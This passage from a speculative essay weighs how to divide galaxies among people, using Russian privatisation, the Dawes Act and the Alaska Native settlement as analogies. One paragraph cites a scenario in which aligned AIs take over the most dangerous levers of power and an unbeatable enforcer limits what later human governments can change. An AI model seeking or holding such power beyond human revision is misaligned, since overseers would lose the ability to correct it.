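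Resale explains only part of this. In most companies, workers and managers chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the voting shares on favourable terms, which left voucher holders to compete for a minority of the shares. By the time the voucher scheme ended in 1994, insiders owned about two-thirds of the typical privatised company. Many of the great fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995. The government borrowed from banks against its stakes in large oil and metal companies, and when it did not repay, the banks acquired the stakes cheaply. Even a complete ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the insider purchases or the 1995 scheme.

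The Russian case shows that people sell cheaply when they need cash and cannot tell what they own. A citizen's dividend would remove much of the need for cash. An enforcer could also protect small shareholders better than Russian courts did, which would make their shares worth more. Even with better legal protection, though, a galaxy would be harder to value than a factory.

The Dawes Act allowed the US government to break up reservations that tribes held in common and assign plots to individuals. The government kept the title to each plot for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it. From 1906, officials could grant full title early to owners they judged competent. Some owners received full title without asking for it, and then lost the land because they could not pay the taxes then due on it.

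Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Around 60 million acres of the loss was land that tribes ceded or that the government declared surplus and opened to settlers. About 27 million acres were allotments that their owners lost through sale or foreclosure. Most of the loss therefore depended on who decided which land was surplus. People could lose out in the same way under any plan that leaves most of space for later authorities to assign.

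An enforcer could keep a waiting period at its full length and block fraudulent sales. The comparison fails more fundamentally because the Act broke up its recipients' own land, mostly against their will, whereas nobody owns the galaxies. Its 25-year wait was about a generation for an allottee, but would be almost nothing to someone who expects to live a million years.

In 1934 Congress ended allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely, which created the opposite problem. Owners could sell only with official approval, and each generation of heirs divided the ownership further. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. It was worth $8,000 and brought in $1,080 a year, but cost an estimated $17,560 a year to administer. The owner of the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. Inalienable stars could end up the same way if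 their owners had many heirs and no way to combine their shares.

Alaska provides the best evidence for a ban on sales. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims for 44 million acres and $962.5 million, and put both under the control of new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. The settlement banned the sale of shares until 1991. As the date approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, ancestral land. In 1987 Congress passed amendments, signed early the next year, that kept the ban in place unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. None of the regional corporations has lifted it.

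The ban on selling shares did not stop a corporation from selling timber or borrowing heavily, and Bering Straits Native Corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Shareholders who thought their managers incompetent could not sell their shares and leave. The first shares went only to people alive on the day the law passed. The amendments let shareholders vote to issue new shares to people born later, and several corporations have done so.

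Alaska Natives had strong reasons to keep their shares because the land was their home. A person in Azerbaijan with a claim to three random galaxies has no such attachment and might vote to lift a ban on sales at the first opportunity. But an enforcer could supervise the managers of shared assets far better than a shareholder in a remote village can.

### Correcting mistakes and keeping promises

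Congress could extend the ban in Alaska because it still had the power to change the terms. In a regime with an unbeatable enforcer, later governments can change the division only if the enforcer's instructions allow it. In AI 2040, according to Alexander, aligned AIs take over the most dangerous levers of power around 2040, while humans keep running ordinary policy. Whether humans could change the division would then depend largely on whether the ownership of galaxies counts as ordinary policy.

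The strongest reason to allow changes is that people would make the first division knowing little about what they were dividing. *Carving up the future* points out that within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, Spain and Portugal had agreed to divide the Americas between them, though they had no maps and Columbus insisted he had reached Asia. People dividing galaxies in the 2040s would know where the galaxies are, but perhaps not what they are good for or what kinds of minds will want them.

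A permanent division could also lock in people's values. In the discussion of AI 2040, a commenter worried about handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that no dogma was likely to survive unchanged for more than a few thousand years, and that tolerance has worked better than religious war. Wei Dai suggested that believers might show their loyalty by ordering their AIs to keep them faithful. If he is right, waiting for people to change their minds may not work. Taking believers' galaxies away would be illiberal, so guaranteeing that their children can leave may be a better safeguard.

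The case against reopening the division is that people need to know what they will keep. Suppose Ana can spend 40 credits on a habitat that will be worth 100 when it is finished. If there is a 30 percent chance that a review will take the habitat without payment, she can expect 70 credits on average and should build. If the chance is 70 percent, she can expect only 30 and should not. A review that took back the bare star but paid her for the habitat would not discourage her. Compensation works less well when nobody can tell the original resource from the improvements, as with a star system that machines have turned entirely into compute.

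Reviews also give people something to fight over. If a vote every century could reassign all the stars, factions would spend much of each century preparing for it, and the winner of one vote might abolish all later ones. Staged release avoids this for stars that already have owners, because later rounds would not reassign them. But 90 percent of everything would still be at stake after the first round. Fixing the rule for later rounds in advance, such as equal shares for everyone then alive, would reduce this competition but also give up much of the chance to correct mistakes.

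If the division were left open, later generations could still close it once they knew more, whereas closing it now would be permanent. That is a good reason to begin with small, staged allocations, provided that nobody can take away the minimum people live on. Leaving the division open does not guarantee a better one, since later generations might use their power badly or not at all.

The expansion of the universe limits this flexibility. Distant galaxies will eventually lose all contact with one another, and Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point. People could still redivide resources within their own galaxy after that, but they could no longer transfer stars between galaxies.
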